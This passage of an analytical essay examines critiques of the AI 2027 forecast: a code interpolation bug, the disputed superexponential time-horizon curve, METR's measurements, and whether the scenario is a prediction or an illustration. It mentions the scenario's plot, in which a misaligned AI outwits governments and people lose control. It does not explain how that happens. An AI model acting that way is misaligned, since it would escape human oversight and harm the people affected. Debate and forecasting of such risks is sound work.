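The fitted curve gives the forecasters' dates little independent support, because they had already decided how far to depart from it. This doesn't show that AI would saturate RE-Bench later than they thought.

### The backcast and the interpolation bug

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The team hadn't published one, so titotal made his own with Jurkovic's median values. His backcast put the speed of AI research at around 0.6 in 2022, compared with about 1.1 at the start of the simulation, which implies that research sped up by well over 50% in three years. But Jurkovic estimated in the same supplement that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

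A progress multiplier below 1 also makes no sense unless the AI tools of 2022 were slowing researchers down. According to titotal, the formula gives sensible values for both 2022 and 2025 only if the multiplier for a superhuman coder is lowered to 1.17, which would remove almost all of the expected acceleration. He concluded that the formula was unjustified.

The team traced the problem to a bug in how the code filled in the multipliers between the start and the superhuman coder, a step called interpolation. With Lifland's values, the multiplier has to rise from 1.1 to 8.5. The code increased it by the same percentage for each equal step of progress. Halfway, that gives the geometric mean of the two ends:

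√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this rule to the excess over 1, the part of the speed that AI adds. The excess rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway the multiplier should be:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

He thought that going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% speed-up is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The two rules give the same values at both ends but different values everywhere else.

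| Progress towards the superhuman coder | Multiplier in the published code | Multiplier Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of that distance into the past | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Three quarters of the way | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Under the intended rule, the excess shrinks towards zero in the past, so the multiplier never falls below 1. The bug therefore made modelled research too slow in the past and too fast in the future.

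Lifland's median values give a rough estimate of how much the bug changes the date. With a constant doubling time, reaching a superhuman coder takes 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace, including the four months for cost and speed. AI help shortens this to about 40 calendar months with the bug and about 50 without it. In the superexponential case, 41 months of progress take about 21 calendar months with the bug and 27 without it. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the bug alone moved the median of the whole simulation 9 months later.

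Lifland accepted responsibility and said he should have caught such a simple error. The supplement did not describe the rule precisely enough to prove what he intended. The best evidence of his intention is that the original code stored each multiplier minus 1, which would have been an odd choice if he had wanted the rule the code used.

To test the repaired version, the team collected six people's estimates of past multipliers before looking at the new backcast. The repaired curve fell within the estimates' range of uncertainty. This removes the contradiction that titotal found, but it is a weak test of the model because all six people were team members, scholars working with the project or people who wrote the forecast, and nobody has measured the true multipliers.

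METR's past time horizons are a somewhat firmer basis for comparison. In titotal's backcast, the curve with a constant doubling time matched them tolerably and the superexponential curve matched them poorly. After the bug was fixed, the superexponential curve fitted much better and the constant one did worse on the earliest systems. The team said this good fit was largely luck, since it had not tried a backcast before publication, and that doing so would have exposed the bug.

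### The graph that did not come from the model

*AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons in a note explaining why its authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph's curve ran through METR's measurements of past systems and climbed steeply to the superhuman coder. Members of the team also shared versions of the graph online. When OpenAI released new models, Alexander wrote that their horizons matched the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo said the new data seemed consistent with the scenario's superexponential prediction, though it was "way too early to call".

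titotal couldn't reproduce the curve from the code, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it. It was a simplified sketch. Its caption gave a 15% reduction in difficulty for each doubling, while the model used 10%. The version on the website also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose points would have made the fit look worse. The authors had told titotal that those horizons were too short to mean much. He found this unconvincing, because GPT-3's horizon was 2 seconds and the graph did include GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds.

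Well after his critique, the team found that the sketch didn't match its caption either. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. A logarithm essentially counts doublings, so the reduction applied only when that count doubled, such as from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. This happens only a few times between 8 seconds and several years, so the 15% reduction had little effect on the curve.

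The team then compared the graph with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as happens in the story. The published curve lay at the edge of these runs, rising faster during 2025 but reaching a similar level by early 2027. A corrected sketch was closer to the typical run but still above it in 2025.

The team apologised for the bug and for not using a real run of the model, which Lifland had planned to do before he ran out of time. It said the published curve had "understated our case" rather than strengthened it. Suppose the published curve showed a horizon of 40 minutes on some date and the model's typical run showed 25 (the numbers are invented). A new system with a 40-minute horizon would match the published curve but be well ahead of the model's. So if the team had used the model's own curve, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines.

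This is correct about the direction of the evidence. But a result well above the model's path is also a prediction error, and it wouldn't confirm superexponential growth, since a constant but shorter doubling time could produce it too. The team acknowledged that the new results were minor evidence and mostly concerned the speed of doubling. The results also couldn't show that the model fitted the data, though a reader who mistook the curve for the model's output might have thought they did. This graph alone can't settle whether the presentation as a whole misled people.

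### How far the corrections moved the forecast

The team had offered money for useful criticism, and it paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, whose comments led to larger changes. In May 2025, before titotal's essay appeared, Lifland revised both methods and attributed every change to ideas that Johnson had suggested or inspired. The table gives the effect on Lifland's median dates. (The separate effects don't add up exactly to the totals, because each comes from its own set of 5,000 simulations.)

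| Change in May 2025 | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| A rise in that share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
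| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| A range around the 10% reduction in doubling time | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The largest change came from assuming that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the revised model, each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so AI has to add more and more effort to keep up the pace. Adding a range around the 10% reduction moved the median by only a month, which is less than titotal's complaint about the missing range might suggest, but a very different central value could matter much more.

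These changes moved the median for Method 1 from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the interpolation bug as well moved it to November 2029, 27 months later than the original forecast. The 27 months also include a small effect from the team's own improvements. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Two thirds of the shift came from changes Lifland made before titotal's critique appeared. Most were decisions about how to model AI research, on which careful programmers could differ. A line-by-line code check would have caught the bug but not the neglect of diminishing returns.

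### What the shift says about the model

The first problem titotal sees is how little data there is. METR's graph had 11 points, while he counted nine parameters in Method 1 with everything included and about five more in Method 2. He drew six defensible continuations of the data, in which the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from within a year to never. He endorsed none of them and gave no forecast of his own, because he thought a precise one would only make people overconfident. He advised people to choose plans that would still work if AI developed very differently from what they expected, and not to base life decisions on "shoddy toy models".

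The AI 2027 team liked the six curves and agreed that many futures fit the data. It also agreed with the advice about plans, but argued that nobody can follow it without some idea of the odds. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, would give up a lot now for a career that AI might cut short. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that such AI is far away. The team said that its alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone, and that using both was better.

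JWS, a commenter on titotal's essay, replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight. Lewis's approach answers the law school problem better than refusing to forecast, because it still produces odds, but someone has to decide how to weight the models.

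*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also describes large corrections as normal in a young field. Its example is an earlier model by Tom Davidson, which inspired many of the AI 2027 team's choices. According to the response, fixing a mistaken estimate in Davidson's model moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair defence of the people who build such models, but a weaker defence of the models themselves, because it suggests that a single mistaken input can move their dates by ten years.

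The corrected median of November 2029 lies well inside the range that Lifland published for Method 1 in April 2025, so the correction doesn't contradict his full forecast, which allowed for dates as late as 2039. But it does show that the model was too imprecise to distinguish a median of 2027 from one of 2029, and that difference matters a great deal to a story told month by month. A 30% chance by the end of 2027 would still be high enough to plan for, if the remaining assumptions are sound. The team accepted that the model's ranges were probably too narrow.

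Lifland hadn't relied on the model's median in the first place. His overall median was later because he expected factors the model left out to cause delays more often than speedups.

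## Whether AI progress should be modelled as faster than exponential

The code fix didn't change the timeline model's most disputed assumption. The model gives a 40% to 45% chance that growth is superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. In a June 2025 comment on titotal's essay, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that anyone very confident that growth won't be superexponential should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

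The model handles research speed-ups from AI separately and applies them to every simulated run, including the ones labelled exponential. The team clarified that label after titotal complained about it. The dispute here is whether doublings would get quicker even without these speed-ups, so the calculations below use months of progress at the 2024 pace.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

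Lifland and Jurkovic described their curve in words, and titotal worked out the formula. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9 × T, the third 0.9² × T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches ten times T and never exceeds it. With the median first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. At a steady exponential rate, ten doublings would take the full 45 months. On the superexponential curve, the first ten take about 29 months, and all later doublings, however many there are, fit into the remaining 16.

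| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 working months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43.1 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

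15 minutes ÷ (1 − t/45)^6.58

At 45 months the formula divides by zero, and after that it raises a negative number to a fractional power, so titotal got a complex number when he entered the year 2030. He granted that this doesn't make the curve wrong, because it might be a fair approximation over a shorter period, and the simulation stops using it once the AI reaches the required horizon.

His stronger objection was that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon or the threshold. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still get there within 45 months. A Reddit user tried something similar in the full simulation by replacing the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, but more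 than half of the simulated runs use other curves. On the superexponential curve alone, the 36 extra doublings delay Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months of work by only about 16 months.

The AI 2027 team answered in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the length of a doubling depends on the horizon that AI has already reached. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be 36 doublings further back on the same curve. Each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one after it, so a doubling at that point would take around 16 years, and the horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite.

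This answers the nanosecond example well, which combines a horizon from one part of the curve with a doubling time from another. But the forecast still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling is shorter. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 45 months if it takes 10% less, and 22.5 months if it takes 20% less. By December 2025 the team preferred a first doubling of 5.5 to 6 months and a reduction of 8%. Those fairly small changes raise the limit from 45 months to about 70 or 75.

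### Whether an AI can have an infinite horizon

The team regards the infinity as a reason to choose this kind of curve. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* supports this by quoting METR's original paper on time horizons. METR's researchers reasoned that if an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its success rate never drops below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date. So if people ever build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

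Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in April 2025 without endorsing it. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people, and people's own success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate also keeps falling, its horizon stays finite. By December the team "roughly agree[d]" with METR's researchers and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

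titotal doesn't accept that horizons should shoot to infinity. A horizon of a thousand years covers work that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years alone, and an infinite horizon, taken literally, would involve a task that takes a person forever.

The two sides partly disagree about what a horizon measures. It can mean the working time a skilled person needs for a task, or the task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in it. If it means intrinsic difficulty, an infinite horizon is hard to believe, because some problems will always be too hard for any particular AI. If it means human working time, an infinite horizon only requires the AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that people can do, however long they take. METR and the team both use human working time. Unlike METR, the team also requires the AI to work as fast as a typical engineer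 at the company and to use no more than its share of computing power.

The team expects this built-in acceleration when AI ability is measured in hours of human work, but not on every measure. It expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, to rise steadily with each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. That steady rise would be the equivalent of an exponentially growing horizon.

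Even with that meaning, an infinite horizon requires the AI to keep succeeding on extremely long tasks. The team thinks that an AI with better planning skills than people might do better on longer tasks, since they give it more time and computing power. Or its success rate might fall as tasks get longer but level off above 80%, which would also make the horizon infinite. The team considers it less likely, though far from impossible, that the rate would eventually fall below 80%, making the horizon enormous but finite.

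Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human engineers who work a hundred times faster than usual. Suppose one attempt at a very long project has a 2% chance of success. If the engineers can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an engineer who misunderstands a project is likely to misunderstand it again on the next attempt. It may also be hard to tell which attempt at a decades-long project has succeeded.

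The infinite-horizon argument is valid if people eventually build an AI of the kind it describes, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. The horizon could double every 4.5 months until long after the superhuman coder arrives, and only then start to double faster. Acceleration that late would not make the superhuman coder arrive any sooner. The team accepts that such a late start is conceivable, although it expects a more gradual change.

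### Whether long tasks share the same skills

The team's other argument is a reason to expect acceleration earlier. In the April supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that the gap between one-month and two-month tasks is smaller for people than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. A note to one of their graphs suggested that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. titotal checked this estimate against the curve. Each of those gaps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the curve is consistent with the estimate.

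The team explained the idea more fully in its December reply. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up the work, choosing promising directions, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Anyone working on a long project uses these skills repeatedly, on the whole project and on each of its parts. Long projects therefore require more similar skills than short tasks do, and an AI that gets better at planning should improve at many long projects at once.

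titotal doubts this for people and doubts it even more for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. He thinks an amateur could get through a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. He hasn't worked at an AI company and told readers not to take his word for it, but he wanted the team to find a measurement that would support the claim.

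Lifland has since tried to check the curve against his own experience of programming. He estimated how hard it is to extend a horizon at different lengths, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last when he compared going from 1 to 4 hours with going from 1 to 4 weeks, and 30% less when he compared 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years. His intuition therefore suggests that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He calls this weak evidence, but thinks there is little other evidence available.

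A made-up version of his view shows why it matters where the bend occurs. Suppose each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one week, and each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before.

| Shape of the curve | Months until a horizon of 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Months until a horizon of 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each takes 10% less, from the start | 29 | 37 |
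| Constant up to one week, then 30% less each time | 42 | 47 |

The late bend takes 26 months off the time to Lifland's threshold but only 3 months off the time to Jurkovic's. So an argument about very long tasks does little to shorten the forecast of someone who thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of just a few weeks.

Lifland's May 2025 revision already gave 65% probability to acceleration that begins at some longer time horizon, 25% to acceleration from the start, and 10% to growth that slows down. titotal couldn't see why growth would stay exponential for a while and then change. Lifland replied that going from 100 to 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from 1 to 10 days, but he was less sure that going from 1 to 10 weeks is easier. He was unsure that a delayed start was exactly the right way to model this, but the revision matches his argument better than the original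 curve did.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) has since made part of the comparison that titotal asked for. It used the results of 26 AIs on 228 METR tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time humans take to do it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Outside that range, each doubling of length added roughly the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

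These results don't support a 10% reduction at every doubling from 15 minutes onwards. They also don't refute the team's argument, which is strongest for tasks that take months or years, because none of the 228 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours.

### Other curves through the same points

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 points on METR's graph, each with three adjustable numbers. One had the same form as the AI 2027 curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of about 8.4%. The other, which he called "quadexp", also speeds up but never reaches infinity. Both passed very close to the data, and he considered the difference in fit negligible. By 2030, however, the first had an infinite horizon and the second had a horizon of a few months.

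Most of his six continuations of the data depend on a reason to trust some of the points more than others.

| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest points don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 | Jurkovic's median values, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues without further acceleration | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
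| Quadexp | Slow acceleration that fits all the points | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend | The recent speed-up is noise or a temporary boost | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The 10-hour ceiling in the last row is arbitrary, as titotal says. He included it because technologies often follow an S-curve, whose early part looks like an exponential. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, METR doesn't fit an S-curve because the data show no slowdown and, as with RE-Bench, early points can't determine the ceiling.

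METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and found that an exponential fit the data much better for models released up to March 2025. This is slight evidence against the AI 2027 curve but doesn't rule it out, because that curve is related to the hyperbola but more flexible, and can stay close to an exponential for longer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted in June 2025 that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary. If growth is superexponential, Lifland finds their curve more plausible than quadexp. Anyone who accepts the infinite-horizon argument has to agree with him about the long run. But quadexp could still predict progress better up to the superhuman coder, and it puts that milestone three to five years later than the AI 2027 curve does.

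### METR's measurements since then

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time of the 50% horizon depends on how far back the trend starts:

| Models released | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
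| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the new long-term figure includes their old results.)

Doubling times are shorter when the trend is fitted from later starting dates, but either steady acceleration or a single change of pace could produce this pattern. If the doubling time fell from seven months to three at the start of 2024 and stayed there, a trend fitted from 2019 would still give a long doubling time, one fitted from 2023 a shorter one, and one fitted from 2024 the shortest. METR's researchers had suggested that such a change might be a one-time boost from companies starting to train models to act as agents. The AI 2027 team agrees that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for its faster-than-exponential curve and relies mainly on the two conceptual arguments.

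Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after one month. titotal pointed out that the correction would have the opposite effect. If the older models existed well before their release dates, the gaps between models were longer, and recent progress was slower, than they appear on the graph. The team withdrew the argument.

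The fast recent pace also depends on which tasks METR uses. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, partly because the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also have contributed, because the best models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in METR's January figures the horizon then rose from 60 minutes to 320 in the nine months to Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 3.7 months.

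A few months of data can't settle the shape of the curve. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The choice of dates also matters over short periods. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 26 with GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a doubling time of about seven months if the clock starts when Claude came out, and about five if it starts when *AI 2027* did. (The team's reply has four for the second figure, because it counts 3.2 months between April and August instead of 4.2.)

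The exponential and superexponential curves also stay close together at first. If both start at 15 minutes with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the exponential curve reaches 95 minutes after one year and the superexponential curve reaches 115. After two years they reach 10 and 38 hours, and after three years, 64 hours and about five working years. METR's uncertainty range often runs from half its estimate to twice its estimate, so its measurements couldn't distinguish the two curves after one year. The difference becomes obvious only at task lengths for which METR's set of 228 tasks has few or no examples.

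That problem was already visible in March 2026, when METR (2026) explained a correction to its statistics. A mistaken setting had made its success-rate curves too flat, which overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed half the time. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. This is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest measured pace, so the correction hardly changes the long-term trend. But the 89-day figure, which METR calculated before the fix, is probably slightly too short.

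After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered this to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered it by up to 35%. Human working times are another source of error, because in January METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In a separate note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

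The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon moves the trend line up without making it steeper, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

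In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of time horizons and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR published a new round of evaluations in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

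The result on judgement is a problem for the long-task argument, which assumes that planning skills carry over from one long project to another. Most of METR's earlier tasks have answers that a computer can check, so an AI could get much better at them without learning to choose a good research direction. Ramez Naam makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work. He found that the 80% horizon on that work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend.

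Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. The AI 2027 model already includes that effect separately, in its progress multiplier, so also treating it as evidence that each doubling is inherently easier than the last would count it twice.

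## Prediction, most likely path, illustration or planning exercise

How much the errors in the timeline model matter depends on what the AI 2027 team was claiming. A two-year delay would disprove a prediction that events will follow a schedule, but it would barely affect an illustration of how such events might unfold. Critics and defenders use "scenario" for both, which causes some of their disagreement.

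### Four claims a scenario can make

| Claim | What the author asserts | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | These events will happen | Strong evidence for every step, given the steps before it | One unlikely step, or many slightly uncertain ones |
| Most likely path | No other story this detailed is more probable | A comparison with rival stories | One rival that is more probable |
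| Illustration | Events could happen this way | A possible mechanism for each step, and no contradictions | An impossible step that the story can't do without |
| Planning case | This is worth preparing for | A rough probability, the size of the harm and a measure that would reduce it | Measures that don't work or that cost more than they save |

An author can make one of these claims without the others. The most likely path may still be very unlikely, and an illustration may be a poor planning case because it describes a danger that nobody can do anything about.

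In his most extreme calculation, Marcus treated the scenario as a prediction. He supposed that the dark ending needs eight things to go a certain way, including reliable AI agents, particular political choices and machines with motives of their own. He gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, and treated them as independent, which gives a probability of about one in 26 billion. He offered no evidence for the 5%, and he counted a late step as a failed one. Yet he wrote in the same essay that a late step moves the whole timeline back, which is a reason to expect the catastrophe later rather than to rule it out.

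In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said, without doing the arithmetic, that the probability of "literally this scenario" is extremely small and that every added claim lowers it. The conjunction argument is therefore an objection to a prediction that he doesn't make.

A critic who wants to refute a claim about the most likely path needs to describe a more probable one. Harms came close to doing this when he described a future in which several American companies stay within two months of the leader and people lose control about a year later than in *AI 2027*. If his version is more probable at the same level of detail, *AI 2027* is not the most likely path, even though almost certainly neither story will come true as written.

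Marcus also made an objection that applies even if the scenario is only an illustration. He complained that it presents five AI systems, each more impressive than the last, without explaining how anyone builds them. Agent-2, for instance, keeps improving on training data that other AIs generate. Marcus grants that this works for mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. But nobody knows how to generate reliable data about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy, because nobody can check it. Unless the scenario explains how such systems could be built, it doesn't show that its events could happen. The objection is stronger for the second half of the plot, in which AIs outwit governments, than for the first, which mostly needs AIs that are good at coding and running experiments.

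### What the AI 2027 team claimed

The AI Futures Project opened the scenario by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Marcus objected that the team asserts this without arguing for it. In the same passage, the team called the story its "best guess" about what that impact might look like, adding in a note, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also said that being concrete had meant describing only one of many possible futures.

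These statements are consistent if the team was claiming to describe the most likely path. But on the site, "best guess" covers both most likely values and medians. The team called 2027 its most likely year for AGI, though its median estimates were later, and called the pace of AI progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess".

The team also compared its work to a planning exercise. It called its task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war starting in 2027, but still valuable, like the American military's exercises simulating a war over Taiwan. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds that the American and Chinese armed forces should base decisions on what happens in their wargames.

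The comparison only partly fits. Planners can play the same wargame many times and learn from how the results differ, but *AI 2027* has one storyline with two endings. The team played many games while writing. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team considered turning one into the scenario, but instead wrote the story from scratch and borrowed ideas from the games.

Kokotajlo says he was trying to guess what would actually happen. That doesn't fit the claim that the story is merely illustrative, which a defender might make to escape most criticism. He thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it is written to entertain or to prove a point. He first noticed the difference between the two approaches at a scenario-writing workshop after he joined the research group AI Impacts in 2019. Some participants, including him, wrote timelines with dated events, and others wrote about a day in the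 life of someone in 2035.

Kokotajlo also expects "a lot of similarities" between *AI 2027* and what happens. Someone offering an illustration has no reason to expect that. The team also wanted people to state their disagreements publicly so that everyone could see years later who had been right. Events could hardly prove the story wrong if it only showed what was possible.

This expectation of similarity is the team's boldest claim about the plot as a whole, but it is hard to test because Kokotajlo didn't say how many similarities there should be or which ones matter. Someone who thinks the race and the misaligned AI matter most will judge the story differently from someone who focuses on the timing.

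Some details aren't serious forecasts, either. In the scenario, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. The team had asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress about American politics, but nobody knew what would happen, so it made a best guess. Kokotajlo told Sun not to read too much into it and said he wasn't confident that Vance would even run. The story needed a president, but readers can't easily tell which details the team would defend and which only fill a gap.

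### Whether the presentation misled readers

Marcus calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction made to look like science, with interactive graphs and many citations, in the style of the thriller writer Michael Crichton. He finds no probabilities for rival scenarios and no decision tree comparing them. He guesses that the writers started from one nightmare and tried to make it vivid.

The team describes its method differently, saying that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending and wrote the hopeful one afterwards. If true, that answers the guess about motives but not the complaint about odds. The timelines supplement does give probabilities for the date of a superhuman coder, and Marcus thought its argument was decent. He pointed out that all its forecasters allowed for arrival much later, even after 2050, and that only one was at least 50% confident of arrival by 2027. But readers can't work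 out from a range of dates for one milestone how likely the theft, the vote or either ending is, so they have to take the "best guess" on trust.

titotal has no objection to toy models, which he thinks can be a useful exercise, or to science fiction, which he has written himself. He objects to people treating such models as rigorous research, "stapling them to hypothetical short stories" and promoting the result on podcasts. He suspects that this combination made *AI 2027* go viral. A casual reader who sees five supplements and a page of graphs may assume that the forecast follows from solid data or from a good understanding of what drives AI progress, and he believes neither. The disputed graph of time horizons was part of this complaint.

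Lifland argued that a model plus intuition beats intuition alone, and that publishing a flawed model lets others see where the numbers come from, criticise them and build something better. These are good reasons for building and publishing a model, but titotal objected to how the team presented it.

The team defended its presentation by pointing to its own caveats. It had written that trends and wargames "informed" the scenario, which is weaker than saying that the scenario follows from them, and two notes partway through the story warn that the uncertainty grows. The timelines forecast had no equally explicit warning, so the team later added one saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The team argued that people familiar with AI forecasting already understand how much guesswork is involved, but allowed that it might have explained this better to everyone else.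 Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, and most of them were probably unfamiliar with AI forecasting.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* gave a stronger defence. The commenter, who had been involved in many of the choices behind *AI 2027* and admitted to being biased, thought few accessible works try as hard to be compelling only if their claims are true. That is a good standard, and the published code and detailed footnotes meet it because they make errors easier to find. But the polished design and list of credentials would be just as impressive if the forecast were wrong.

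In an exchange with Lifland, Lunt feared that when 2028 came without a catastrophe, people would lump AI safety in with the prophecy that the world would end in 2012. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty about the dates clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story later once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028. He also agreed that the takeoff forecast was guesswork.

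Lunt replied that the document already had enough disclaimers and that more wouldn't help. He thought its precise, academic appearance contradicts them, and that a specific story makes its authors sound more confident than they are. Lifland also objected to calling the team's guesses "arbitrary", because the team had spent far longer on these questions than almost anyone else and had some record of past forecasts. Lunt thought neither fact made the team's guesses better than his own.

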